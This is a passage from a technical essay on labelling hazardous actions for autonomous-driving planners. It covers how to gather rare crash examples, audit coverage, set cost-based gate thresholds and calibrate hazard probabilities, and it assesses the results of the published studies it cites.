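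The comparison also works poorly for drivers who fail to act in time. A driver who holds a constant speed into a stationary queue does exactly what the passive version does, so $d_i$ is zero and the label is neutral. A driver who brakes too late and still crashes may even be labelled safe, because braking made the outcome less bad. Engineers labelling a planner's candidates would do better to compare each one with the best available action than with the passive one.

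### Logical rules for lane changes

Rules can also be learned from examples. Sharifi and Fallah (2023), in *Symbolic Imitation Learning*, divide the space around a car on a motorway into eight sectors, such as front, right and back right. For each situation they record which sectors contain a vehicle, whether that vehicle is faster or slower than the car, and whether there is a lane on each side. They then use their own knowledge of driving to mark the situations in which a given move would be unsafe. A program searches for a short logical rule that covers all the marked situations and none of the others.

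The program produced a rule that a lane change to the right is unsafe if the right sector is occupied or there is no valid lane on the right. The rule for moving left is the same, with left in place of right. Engineers can easily read and correct rules like these, unlike the weights of a neural network.

All ten rules that Sharifi and Fallah learned have an accuracy of 100%, but this is less impressive than it sounds. The examples for the right-hand rule consist of 768 unsafe situations and 256 others. The rule depends on two yes-or-no facts, and three of their four combinations are unsafe. Since 768 is exactly three quarters of the 1,024 examples, the situations appear to be spread evenly over the possible combinations and labelled by a rule the researchers already had in mind. The program recovered that rule, but the 100% accuracy doesn't show how often the rule would predict a real collision.

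The sectors also leave out a lot. For example, the rule does not forbid moving into the right lane in front of a car coming up fast from behind, because that car is in the back-right sector. Sharifi and Fallah have separate rules for "dangerous" moves, which include staying in the lane when that could be risky. They mark 87 situations as dangerous for staying in the lane and 320 as dangerous for moving right. Having two levels is useful for a gate, which could always reject unsafe moves and accept a dangerous one only when every alternative is worse.

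### Labels from simulated driving

In a simulator, engineers can rerun the same scene with each action and observe the outcome. The reinforcement-learning agent that Shafaei and colleagues propose for unlikely accidents would produce labels similarly. The agent's list would replace labelling by hand, and the reward would determine how severe each hazard is, so engineers would use their judgement to design the reward function instead of to label individual actions.

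The reward right after an action can be misleading, because a car that accelerates towards a queue may collect good rewards for two seconds before it crashes. The label therefore has to include later rewards, usually as a sum that gives less weight to the more distant ones:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

The rewards that follow an action also depend on what the agent does next. After a risky acceleration, an expert may brake at the last moment, which makes the acceleration look harmless, while a beginner may crash. Labels based on these rewards may therefore be wrong for a planner that drives differently from both.

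*Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) adds a supervisor that checks each action before the agent carries it out. The supervisor predicts whether nearby drivers will change lanes, then projects all positions 0.7 seconds ahead. An action is unsafe if it would bring the car within a set distance of another vehicle (given as 18 metres). The supervisor replaces an unsafe lane change with staying in the lane, and unsafe acceleration with slowing down. It also keeps the rejected action as a training example, with the collision penalty attached.

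This produces examples of hazardous actions without any crashes, but nobody sees what the rejected actions would have led to. A car closing on another at 7 metres per second gains only about five metres in 0.7 seconds, so much of what the supervisor labels a collision may be ordinary following at 15 metres. The training data then include a crash that would not have happened, and nothing later corrects the label. Every collision also carries the same penalty (2,000 points, while driving at the target speed earns 10 points a step), so the penalty does not distinguish a scrape from a fatal impact.

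The agent had no collisions in 1,500 training runs with the supervisor, compared with 129 without it. However, the simulated drivers chose their lane changes with the same model that the supervisor used to predict them. Chen and colleagues had fitted that model to one person's choices in a driving simulator, and it matched 83% of them. All the runs used one 400-metre stretch of road with two other vehicles. The result shows that the supervisor works when its predictions are right, but they would be wrong much more often with real drivers.

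### Human judgement

Human labellers can consider things that the rules leave out, such as whether a pedestrian has noticed the car, but their labels depend heavily on what they are asked to judge. Stoler and colleagues selected 144 crash scenes from about 1,000 surveillance videos of accidents, excluding those with poor images, unavoidable collisions or too little footage before the crash. They labelled 385 road users as aggressors (155), recipients (162) or bystanders (68). They also labelled each road user's manoeuvres as safe, neutral or unsafe, according to whether the behaviour had made the situation better or worse.

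These labels describe conduct, so a driver can crash and still be labelled safe. In one scene, a car that brakes to soften a collision is labelled "safe", while a cyclist who fails to react is labelled "unsafe". Of the 117 unsafe labels, 83 went to road users who made no manoeuvre. The automatic comparison with passive driving would probably have labelled most of those neutral, because its baseline is doing nothing. A hazard classifier trained on either set of labels would learn to predict something other than the chance of a crash.

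Counts like these do not show whether a second person would have chosen the same labels. Teams can check by giving the same clips to two people separately, but simple agreement is misleading when hazards are rare. If two annotators each call 5% of clips hazardous at random, they still agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

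Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Two annotators who agree on 95% of these clips have a kappa of only about 0.47. The clips they disagree on are worth keeping separate, since they are probably also hard for a classifier. Automatic labels can conflict too, as the two sets of labels did in the lane-change study by Scheel and colleagues.

### Choices to make before labelling

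Whether an action is labelled safe or hazardous can depend on how far ahead it is simulated. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a queue 50 metres away, and the candidate action is to hold that speed. The car would reach the queue after 3.3 seconds, so a four-second simulation labels the action hazardous. A 0.7-second simulation labels it safe, because the car is still nearly 40 metres from the queue and can brake. The longer horizon suits a car that commits to the whole plan, while the shorter one suits a car that replans several times a second. Engineers can also define a hazard by whether a safe fallback is still possible.

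The labels also need severity levels. Recording what the car hit and at what speed is better than a single yes or no, because detailed labels can be merged later but the merging can't be undone. Failures that are not crashes, such as running a red light on an empty road, need the same detail.

Fault also needs its own label. NAVSIM counts only collisions for which the car is responsible. If a candidate makes the car brake so sharply that the vehicle behind hits it, that vehicle may be judged at fault, and the candidate keeps its full collision score. This is reasonable for comparing planners, but a passenger can be hurt whoever is at fault. Stoler and colleagues label a road user's role separately from the safety of each manoeuvre, so they can describe a driver who did not cause the crash but reacted badly to it.

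The last choice is how to label actions that are legal but unwise, such as driving at the speed limit past a ball that has just rolled into the road. If no child follows the ball in the recording, the candidate can get a perfect EPDMS. Conversely, briefly entering the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle may break a rule but still be sensible. *DriveCritic* (2025) criticizes EPDMS for this lack of context and proposes using a vision-language model to bring judgements closer to people's.

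When annotators or rules can't determine whether an action is safe, engineers can leave its label out of training instead of marking it safe. Guo and colleagues tried this with scenes in which the human driver had failed a test. Across the test scenes, the planner kept to its lane better when they dropped the affected labels than when they marked every candidate as a pass.

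## Getting enough rare hazards into the training data

Engineers can only label situations that are in their data, and most hazards are not. Adding a negative class does not add the missing hazards, although Shafaei and colleagues expect it to provide assurance about rare situations.

If a softmax has a "crash" class but the training data contains no crashes, the network learns to give that class almost no probability in any scene, and a gate that relies on this probability never starts the fallback. With the usual cross-entropy loss, each training step pushes the raw score $z_k$ of every class in proportion to $y_k - p_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. For "crash", $y_k$ is always 0, so every step pushes its score down.

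A class with plenty of examples can also be missing some kinds of hazard. For example, a class called "crash or off road" could contain a thousand recordings of cars drifting onto the verge but none of an oncoming motorcycle.

### How rare crashes are

Waymo publishes crash figures for its driverless taxis, which had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026. The taxis had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates were 0.01 for the taxis and 0.21 for human drivers.

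These are the company's own figures, but an outside study reached a similar conclusion. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reviewed federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police and found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. TechSpot, a technology news site, gives the comparable rate for human drivers as 4.06.

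At these rates, a classifier has very few examples to learn from. Waymo's ChauffeurNet was trained on the equivalent of 60 days of continuous driving. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that is about 29,000 miles, in which ordinary drivers would have about 0.1 injury crashes. A company would need around nine such data sets to expect one injury crash, or about fifty if its vehicles drove as safely as Waymo's taxis.

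Each crash is also an example of only one kind of hazard. In those 271.3 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, eight with motorcyclists and nine with cyclists. The largest group was 88 rear-end crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so in some of these its car may have been waiting at a light, and the recording would contain no hazardous action by the planner.

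### Why more ordinary driving helps so little

Collecting more of the same data is a slow remedy, for reasons that Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, set out mathematically. Training moves a network's weights along an average gradient, which the software estimates from $n$ examples. Let $X_i$ be the gradient from example $i$, and let $B$ be the set of critical events, such as crashes and near misses. Liu and Feng assume that the gradients from all other driving average out to zero. The individual gradients are not zero, however, so they add noise. The usual estimate is $\mu_1$ below, and $\mu_2$ is an alternative that ignores the noise by counting only the critical events:

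$$\mu_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} X_i, \qquad \mu_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in B} X_i$$

Both are correct on average, but the usual one varies far more:

$$\text{Var}(\mu_1) \geq \frac{1}{\rho_B}\,\text{Var}(\mu_2)$$

Here $\rho_B$ is the share of critical events among the examples. If it is one in a million, the usual estimate has at least a million times the variance. This result assumes that gradients are about as large in ordinary driving as in critical events. Liu and Feng expect this to hold mainly at the start of training, when the weights are random, so the difference in variance probably narrows later.

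Ignoring ordinary driving reduces the noise but doesn't produce more critical events. If the critical events all have similar gradients, the relative error of $\mu_2$ is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\rho_B}$. Reducing the error to 10% then takes about 100 critical events. If one example in a million is critical, engineers would have to record about 100 million examples to find that many, so they need a way to get critical events without waiting for them to occur.

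Liu and Feng argue that $B$ must include near misses in which the vehicle avoided a crash, as well as crashes, because training has to compare what went wrong with what went right. A hazard classifier therefore needs safe examples that closely resemble each kind of hazardous action. They also point out that much of a crash recording may be uneventful until somebody makes a dangerous move. If engineers label all thirty seconds of such a recording "hazardous", most of the footage they label will show normal driving.

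### Where negative examples can come from

Near misses and takeovers are the easiest to collect because test fleets already produce them. Liu and Feng cite a rate of about one disengagement per 50,000 miles from California's 2021 reports. A disengagement is a case where the automated system stops driving, often because a safety driver takes over. That rate is about thirty times the rate of injury crashes for Waymo's taxis, though the two figures come from different fleets and years. A takeover interrupts the action, so nobody knows whether the car would have crashed. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened, which introduces errors into the labels. Safety drivers also take over only when they notice something wrong.

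The most direct way to collect crash data is to cause crashes. *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta, 2017) describes a drone built at Carnegie Mellon University solely to collide with objects. It followed simple random paths until it hit something, and did this 11,500 times. Both the negative and positive training examples came from these flights, so they showed the same surroundings. A drone trained on them could navigate cluttered spaces with people moving about. Engineers can't deliberately crash cars in traffic, and a test track with dummies offers far less variety, so they have to generate most crashes in simulation.

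In 2018, Bansal and colleagues created examples of crashes by distorting recorded trajectories, and several later planners have trained on similar data. These examples are easy to produce, and their surroundings are real. But the distortion changes only the car's own path, so the car can only hit what was already in the recording. A recording of a quiet street may contain a kerb and some parked cars, but distorting the car's path can't add a child running out between them. Planners that use camera images have a further problem, because the recorded images no longer match the car's altered position unless someone renders new ones.

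A search program can look for new hazards by changing what other vehicles do. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) used one to test the planner in Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. Apollo's planner is conventional software, so Kim and colleagues could read from its code how it moves between situations such as following a lane and turning at traffic lights. They combined 30 of these transitions with different manoeuvres by one other vehicle to get 712 starting scenarios. The program then varied the other vehicle's position, movement and speed, ran each variant in a simulator, and used a score to choose which to vary again. The score combined the distance between the vehicles with the Apollo car's position and angle in its lane.

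SafePlanner found 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests, or about one in forty. In nine hours, random testing found only four distinct faults, 40% of what SafePlanner found. But many of the 520 behaviours share a cause: Kim and colleagues sorted them into 156 distinct cases and traced these to 15 root causes. Fifty of the failures, for instance, came from a fault in planning lane changes. In their example, the centres of two lanes were 3.88 metres apart but the software allowed at most 3.8, so the car never changed lanes.

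Only 22 of the 520 are definitely collisions, and another 91 come from two faults that sometimes led to a collision and sometimes left the car stuck. In the other 407, the car got stuck, didn't reach its destination or failed to complete an emergency manoeuvre. More than 20,000 tests therefore produced at most 113 crashes, from four causes. The set-up also leaves out 50 of Apollo's 80 transitions and has no pedestrians. Its only other vehicle always travels in the same direction as the car, so the oncoming motorcycle could not have appeared.

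Programs can also generate dangerous traffic for training, but according to Stoler and colleagues, earlier generators often make the other drivers far more aggressive than real ones because they reward near-collisions or harsh evasive moves. Stoler and colleagues instead selected behaviour that resembled that of road users in real crash videos. Planners trained against this traffic had success rates 9.2% higher on average across seven test settings. However, the real crash data came from only the 144 scenes they had labelled, with positions that software estimated from the footage.

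If all the hazardous examples come from a simulator and all the safe ones from real roads, a classifier can score perfectly by telling simulated scenes from real ones, without learning to recognize hazards. Engineers can prevent this by taking safe and hazardous examples from the same source, as Gandhi and colleagues did with their drone flights.

### Unsafe trajectories close to the driver's

Hard negatives, hazardous trajectories close to the one a good driver took, best show where safe driving ends. Zhang and colleagues collected them on a large scale for a method called NegWAM. They started with a planner that predicts future camera images along with its own trajectory. Sampling it repeatedly did not produce useful failures, because eight trajectories for the same scene differed by only 0.02 metres on average. They turned instead to the list of about 16,000 typical trajectories that GTRS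 uses.

For each training scene, they compared every trajectory on the list with the driver's, using the average distance between matching points:

$$a = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert p^t - p^t_{\text{driver}} \rVert$$

The negatives were trajectories with a distance $a$ between 0.3 and 1.0 metres and an EPDMS of zero. At least one such trajectory existed for 85.8% of the training samples. Most negatives were towards the far end of the distance range, with a median of 0.80 metres and only about 9% closer than half a metre.

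Zhang and colleagues used the negatives in two ways. The first is a penalty that pushes the planner's trajectory away from each negative. The penalty is $\max(0,\ 0.9a - d)$, where $a$ is the negative's distance from the driver's path and $d$ is its distance from the planner's trajectory. For a negative 0.8 metres from the driver's path, the penalty starts when the planner's trajectory comes within 0.72 metres of the negative. The penalty is zero if the planner copies the driver exactly, so it does not work against imitation. The second is a temporary branch of the network, the closest thing in NegWAM to a hazard classifier, which learns to score the driver's trajectory above the negatives in the same scene.

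Zhang and colleagues tested the result on navhard, NAVSIM's set of difficult scenes. The original planner had an EPDMS of 37.7, and the same amount of extra training without negatives raised it only to 38.2. The planner scored 39.1 with the penalty alone, 38.8 with the temporary branch alone, and 40.4 with both. The negatives therefore account for 2.2 points of the 2.7-point gain. The 40.4 is somewhat optimistic because it is the best score from several settings they tried on navhard itself, but even the worst setting scored 39.0.

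Nearly all of this improvement comes from the car staying on the road. The table gives percentage scores for the original planner and NegWAM. The follow-up scenes artificially continue the recorded ones, with surrounding traffic that reacts to the car. The navtest scenes are more routine.

| | Original planner | NegWAM |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Stays on the drivable area** | | |
| navhard, recorded scenes | 88.7 | 94.4 |
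| navhard, follow-up scenes | 75.8 | 78.0 |
| navtest | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| **Causes no collision** | | |
| navhard, recorded scenes | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| navhard, follow-up scenes | 79.5 | 79.2 |
| navtest | 98.4 | 98.1 |

In the recorded scenes of navhard, the planner left the drivable area about half as often as before (5.6%, down from 11.3%). Its collision scores fell slightly in all three sets, but the drops are too small to conclude much from.

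The choice of negatives may explain this. A car driving near a kerb can leave the road by moving less than a metre sideways, whereas hitting another vehicle often takes a mistake in timing or a different manoeuvre. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their distance measure does not capture timing or relative speed, and that a zero score does not distinguish between types of failure. If most of the negatives are departures from the road, the planner will mainly have learned to stay on it. A count of the negatives by type of failure would settle the question. Zhang and colleagues also tried the negatives and training method of an earlier system, BeyondDrive, on the same planner. The planner then scored lower overall, at 38.8, but its collision score in the follow-up scenes rose from 79.5 to 81.2.

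One of NegWAM's failures fits this explanation. The human driver overtook a stopped vehicle on the left, but NegWAM drove straight into the back of it, although the original planner had slowed down in time. The straight path was probably more than a metre from the driver's path on average, so it would have been excluded from the negatives.

The benefits also did not carry over to harder driving. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with realistic images that neither version had trained on, the overall driving score rose from 27.2 to 30.6. All of that gain came from the easy scenes, where the score rose from 64.0 to 81.7. The score fell from 16.1 to 15.8 in the medium scenes, from 16.1 to 14.2 in the hard scenes, and from 12.6 to 10.8 in the extreme scenes. The drop in the hard scenes is about an eighth, although Zhang and colleagues describe that result as nearly unchanged.

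Trajectories like these are useful for training a hazard classifier, but they cover only small deviations from good driving. The classifier would also need examples of larger mistakes, such as failing to slow down at all. In the 14.2% of samples with no negatives, the planner trained only on what the driver did.

### Crash reports as precedents

Crash reports describe larger mistakes that drivers really made, but they are incomplete. According to IIHS, the police never hear about roughly half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. The reports are also written accounts without camera images or exact positions. They don't show how often other drivers did the same thing without crashing, so nobody can estimate a hazard probability from them alone.

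Patrikar and colleagues used crash reports without training a network on them. They took about 1,400 reports from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, and had a language model rewrite each one from the point of view of a driver involved. For example, "V1 was travelling eastbound" becomes a description of what "the ego vehicle" did. Other models then turned the crash reports and ordinary drives from nuScenes into short descriptions of the road, the car and the surrounding traffic. For each new scene and proposed action, the system looks up the most similar cases and gives them to a vision-language model, GPT-4o, which judges the action.

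To test it, human annotators labelled 1,275 pairs of a scene and an action. The ten possible actions included stopping, accelerating, merging left and nudging right. Each pair was unsafe, safe (legal and free of danger, but not what a sensible driver would do) or reasonable (safe and a likely choice), with 425 pairs of each kind. The table shows how many actions of each kind the model recognised.

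| Cases given to the model | Reasonable actions recognised | Unsafe actions recognised |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 24% | 72% |
| Ordinary drives only | 27% | 68% |
| Ordinary drives and crash reports | 53% | 50% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the crash reports. With them, the model recognised about 110 more reasonable actions but missed about 76 more unsafe ones. Patrikar and colleagues present this mainly as a success, because without the reports the model was too cautious and called 41% of the reasonable actions unsafe. For a gate, the result is mixed at best, since half of the unsafe actions would now get through.

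Many of the mistakes happened when none of the reports closely matched the scene. Patrikar and colleagues think the model could then treat the lack of a matching crash as weak evidence that the action was safe. They expect this to happen less with a larger and more varied collection of reports, and they suggest telling the model to consider possible failures whenever it finds no close match, but they tested neither remedy.

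Another version of the model was tested that generates alternative actions before judging the proposed one, looks up similar cases for each and compares them. It still recognised 53% of the reasonable actions, and its recognition of the merely safe ones rose from 58% to 66%. The share of unsafe actions that it called reasonable fell from 36% to 24%. This drop is encouraging, but it only helps if the model calls those actions unsafe instead, because a gate would let through actions labelled "safe" as well as those labelled "reasonable".

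The experiment is only indirect evidence about how a trained classifier would behave, because the reports were used as reference material rather than training data. But a trained classifier can make the same mistake. If all its examples of one kind of junction are safe, it will tend to rate every action there as safe, including any that would lead to a crash.

### Auditing coverage

Before anyone relies on a hazard classifier, its engineers should be able to show which hazards it has trained on. They can do this with a table that counts the examples of each type of hazard in each type of scene. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, each cell gives the number of separate events, followed by the number of frames (single moments in a recording).

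| | City street | Junction | Motorway |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leaves the drivable area | 410 (8,200) | 150 (3,000) | 95 (1,900) |
| Hits a vehicle ahead | 60 (1,200) | 35 (700) | 0 |
| Hits an oncoming vehicle | 12 (240) | 3 (9,000) | 0 |
| Hits a pedestrian or cyclist | 8 (160) | 0 | 0 |

This data set has 24,400 hazardous frames, but 85% of its 773 events are departures from the road, and four of the twelve cells are empty. Frame counts also overstate how well the data set covers collisions with oncoming vehicles at junctions. This hazard has the most frames, 9,000, but they all come from three simulated crashes rerun many times with small changes.

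Engineers therefore have to decide what counts as a separate event. Frames from one recording belong together, as do distorted copies of one trajectory and reruns of one simulated scenario. Zhang and colleagues draw up to sixteen negatives from a scene at each training step, but these are different errors in the same situation. SafePlanner's 520 failures could count as 156 events or as 15. The lower figure suits someone repairing the software. The higher figure is probably better for training a classifier, which learns from traffic situations, because one software fault can cause failures in several of them. Whatever the rule, all the frames from one event should go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the classifier may do well in the test by recognising crashes it saw in training.

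Each cell also needs a count of similar safe actions and a record of where its examples came from. If a cell had sixty simulated collisions but no simulated safe driving, the model could learn the shortcut described earlier. Repeating examples in a cell that has only a few doesn't improve coverage, and it distorts the predicted probabilities, which engineers then have to correct.

The counts should come from what happened in the recordings and simulations, not from a test plan. Kim and colleagues measured which parts of Apollo's planner ran during their tests. The tests reached 83.63% of the functions of interest, but only 63.22% of the possible outcomes of decisions in the code. For example, the planner is supposed to creep forward before turning right at a traffic light, but the simulated car always picked up speed so quickly that the software skipped this step. A list of planned tests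 would have included right turns at traffic lights without showing that the step never ran.

The published table should include the empty cells. Some may fall outside the vehicle's intended use, but the engineers should say so explicitly, since even a motorway occasionally has a wrong-way driver or a person on foot. For the other empty cells, they can look for more data, simulate the hazard or keep the vehicle away from that type of scene. Driving more miles will fill some cells only very slowly. After 271.3 million miles, Waymo had still counted no single-vehicle crashes in which an airbag went off.

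## Deciding when the gate should act

A hazard classifier gives each candidate action a number, and the gate needs a rule for turning that number into a decision. The 2018 proposal avoids the problem because its network outputs a class. The earlier examples used an arbitrary limit of 0.1. Engineers can derive a better limit from how serious each of the two kinds of error is.

### A threshold from costs

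Let $p$ be the probability that the candidate action leads to a hazard, $C_m$ the cost of a missed hazard and $C_f$ the cost of a needless fallback. The fallback doesn't always work, so let $r$ be the share of hazards that it fails to avert. Carrying out the action has an expected cost of $pC_m$. Starting the fallback costs $C_f$ if the action was safe and $rC_m$ on average if it was hazardous. The gate should act when the fallback is cheaper:

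$$(1-p)\,C_f + p\,r\,C_m < p\,C_m \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + (1-r)\,C_m}$$

If a missed hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a needless fallback, and the fallback fails 30% of the time, the gate should act when the probability of a hazard exceeds 1/701, or about 0.14%. It should therefore reject even an action that is 99.8% likely to be safe. If the fallback fails 90% of the time, the threshold rises to about 1%, because the car gains less by using it. With a 30% failure rate, the limit of 0.1 (10%) would be appropriate if a missed hazard were only about 13 times as bad as a needless fallback.

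Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general formula for decisions of this kind and warns against measuring costs from different baselines. The calculation above makes a small error of this kind because it leaves out the delay to passengers when the hazard is real. Counting $C_f$ in both cases moves the threshold from 1/701 to 1/700, which makes no practical difference here. The correction would matter if the fallback were nearly as costly as the hazard, as when a car stops on a motorway to avoid a scrape.

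Costs can also vary from case to case. Elkan's example is credit card fraud, where the loss depends on the size of the transaction. For a car, the loss depends on what it hits and how fast. If the classifier estimates a separate probability $p_k$ for each type of hazard, the gate can add up the harm that the fallback would avert and act when

$$\sum_k p_k\,(1-r_k)\,C_k > C_f.$$

A small chance of hitting a pedestrian can then start the fallback when a larger chance of clipping a kerb does not.

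Papers often publish thresholds without such a calculation. For example, *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) uses a collision probability threshold of 0.01 in 100 simulated trials with two vehicles at a junction. With the same 30% failure rate, that threshold implies that a crash is about 140 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Rare hazards and frequent false alarms

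A planner that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If one action in 100,000 is hazardous, the planner proposes an average of 0.36 hazardous actions an hour. A classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly rejects 0.1% of the safe ones produces about 0.34 true alarms and 36 false alarms an hour. The table compares this planner with one a hundred times safer. The last two rows use the penalties given above, measured in needless fallbacks.

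| | 1 hazardous action in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| True alarms per hour | 0.34 | 0.0034 |
| False alarms per hour | 36 | 36 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 0.94% | 0.0095% |
| Harm averted per hour | 239 | 2.4 |
| Cost of false alarms per hour | 36 | 36 |

The gate is worth having with the first planner, even though more than 99% of its alarms are false, but with the second planner it does fifteen times as much harm as it prevents. A better planner therefore needs either a better classifier or a higher threshold, which would catch fewer hazards.

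The calculation also assumes that the thirty-sixth false alarm in an hour does no more harm than the first. A car that stopped every 100 seconds would be unusable, and following drivers might run into it. Engineers may therefore want to limit the rate of false alarms as well as assign a penalty to each. A limit of one an hour means wrongly rejecting at most about one safe action in 36,000, and a limit of one every hundred hours means at most about one in 3.6 million.

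### Waiting for more frames

The gate can reduce false alarms by acting only after the classifier gives several high scores in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent and each frame had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three in a row would be one in a billion. At ten frames a second, the car would have about one false alarm every 28,000 hours.

But successive frames are nearly identical. If the classifier mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, it will probably do so again a tenth of a second later. Suppose a false alarm in one frame has an 80% chance of continuing in the next. The 36 false frames an hour then form about 7.2 episodes, each lasting five frames on average. Requiring three flagged frames in a row before the gate acts removes only the shorter episodes and leaves about 4.6 an hour. A second sensor that makes different mistakes would add more evidence than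 a second frame from the same sensor.

Waiting also leaves less distance for braking. Using three frames instead of one takes another 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels three metres. If the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 19 metres to stop. It can therefore wait two seconds if a queue is 50 metres ahead, but less than a tenth of a second if a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead. A fixed delay is too long for some hazards, so the gate could wait when the hazard is distant and act on a single frame when it is close.

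Predicting further ahead gives the gate more time, but those predictions are less reliable. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a monitor that checks whether the vehicle can still complete its trip. On runs with no injected faults, the false rejection rate rose from 1% to 11% as the horizon grew from one prediction step to six. With the shortest horizons, the monitor reacted too late to faults, and a horizon of four steps gave the best compromise. The trip success rates on the fault-free runs are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few runs, so the best horizon could easily change in a larger test.

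The gate also needs a rule for ending the fallback. With a single threshold, an estimate that hovers around 0.14% would make the car start and stop braking several times a second. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two designs for aircraft. An unlatched system can switch back and forth frequently, while a latched one stays with the backup controller until specified conditions are met. A car could similarly start its fallback at 0.14% and end it only after the estimate has stayed below 0.05% for two seconds.

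Alarms last for several frames, so it matters how they are counted. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a study of adaptive cruise control, reports the fallback as a share of executed steps. At ten steps a second, 36 fallback steps could be one 3.6-second fallback or 36 separate ones of 0.1 seconds each, so a count of episodes is also useful. The study's tests had to be rerun because the first records did not give the cause of each fallback.

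### Turning scores into probabilities

The cost threshold works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the actions it scores at 0.01 are hazardous. Networks are not automatically calibrated, and deliberately oversampling hazards in training removes calibration. If half of the training examples are hazardous, a score of 0.99 means a 99% chance of hazard only where half of all actions are hazardous.

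Elkan shows how to correct for this. Let $b$ be the share of hazardous examples in training, $b'$ the base rate on the road, $p$ the predicted probability and $p'$ the corrected one. The correction multiplies the predicted odds by the ratio of the real prior odds to the training prior odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

A score of 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1. Balanced data have prior odds of 1 to 1, and a base rate of one in 10,000 has prior odds of 1 to 9,999, so the corrected odds are 99 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1%. This is seven times the threshold of 0.14%, so the gate acts. At a base rate of one in 100,000, the same score gives a probability of about 0.1%, and the gate lets the action through. The threshold on the raw score is 0.935 for a base rate of one in 10,000 and 0.993 for one in 100,000. The gate's decision therefore depends on small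 differences between high scores and on a base rate that engineers may know only roughly.

The same correction applies to the earlier example in which engineers repeated every crash 100 times. Dividing the odds by 100 brings the crash probability from 0.76 back to 0.031.

The formula assumes that only the proportions of hazardous and safe examples have changed, and that the examples within each class still resemble the actions found on the road. Repeating every crash the same number of times satisfies this assumption, but adding thousands of simulated departures from the road violates it by changing which hazards the class contains. A classifier trained on such data may overestimate the risk near kerbs and underestimate it near cyclists, and no single multiplier can fix both errors. Hard negatives cause the same problem because engineers choose them for being close to a good driver's path.

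Elkan advises training on the data in their natural proportions and applying the cost threshold afterwards. He bases this advice on an analysis of Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. The variance that Liu and Feng calculated makes this approach impractical for a neural network trained on data with one critical event per million examples, so engineers will usually need to oversample these events and then correct for the oversampling.

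They should then check the result against new data, but hazards are so rare that this takes a lot of driving. Among 7,000 separate actions with a true hazard probability of 0.14%, about ten will be hazardous, and chance alone could easily make it seven or thirteen. Overall measures can hide poor hazard predictions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. With one hazard in 100,000 actions, a classifier that always outputs zero has a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.00001.

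Planners that calculate collision probabilities from predicted movements also have calibration errors. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) cites several studies in which robots were too cautious, colliding much less often than their risk limit allowed. Too much uncertainty can also make a planner take too much risk. If a cyclist's position is very uncertain, the planner spreads the probability over a large area, and the share that overlaps the car's path may fall below the threshold. The paper notes that researchers rarely check these probabilities in closed-loop driving.

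### Limiting missed hazards

Engineers can also make some errors more expensive during training. In *Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees*, Chen, Rosolia and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict what nearby vehicles on a motorway might do in the next three seconds. They reduced more than 140,000 recorded trajectories to 17 typical ones. For each vehicle, the network gives every typical trajectory $i$ an output $y_i$ between 0 and 1, and the training loss is

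$$J = \sum_i \begin{cases} w_1\max(0,\gamma_1-y_i) & \text{if the driver took } i\\ w_0\max(0,y_i-\gamma_2) & \text{if not, and } i \text{ avoids a collision}\\ w_{\bar 0}\max(0,y_i-\gamma_2) & \text{if not, and } i \text{ causes a collision.}\end{cases}$$

The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set how high or low an output must be to avoid a penalty. Chen and colleagues make $w_{\bar 0}$ larger than $w_0$, which increases the penalty for wrongly predicting a trajectory that would cause a collision. This discourages false alarms about other drivers. A hazard classifier would usually need the opposite, a larger penalty for giving a hazardous action a low score. As with oversampling, the extra weight would distort the probabilities.

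After training, Chen and colleagues set a threshold for each typical trajectory to limit misses. The network had to score a trajectory at or above its threshold to consider it possible. They set each threshold to the network's lowest output for that trajectory among cases where a driver took it, using data the network had not seen. With 63,786 examples, they could say with 99% confidence that the network would rule out the driver's actual trajectory less than 0.039% of the time. In a separate test, it did so 0.016% of the time.

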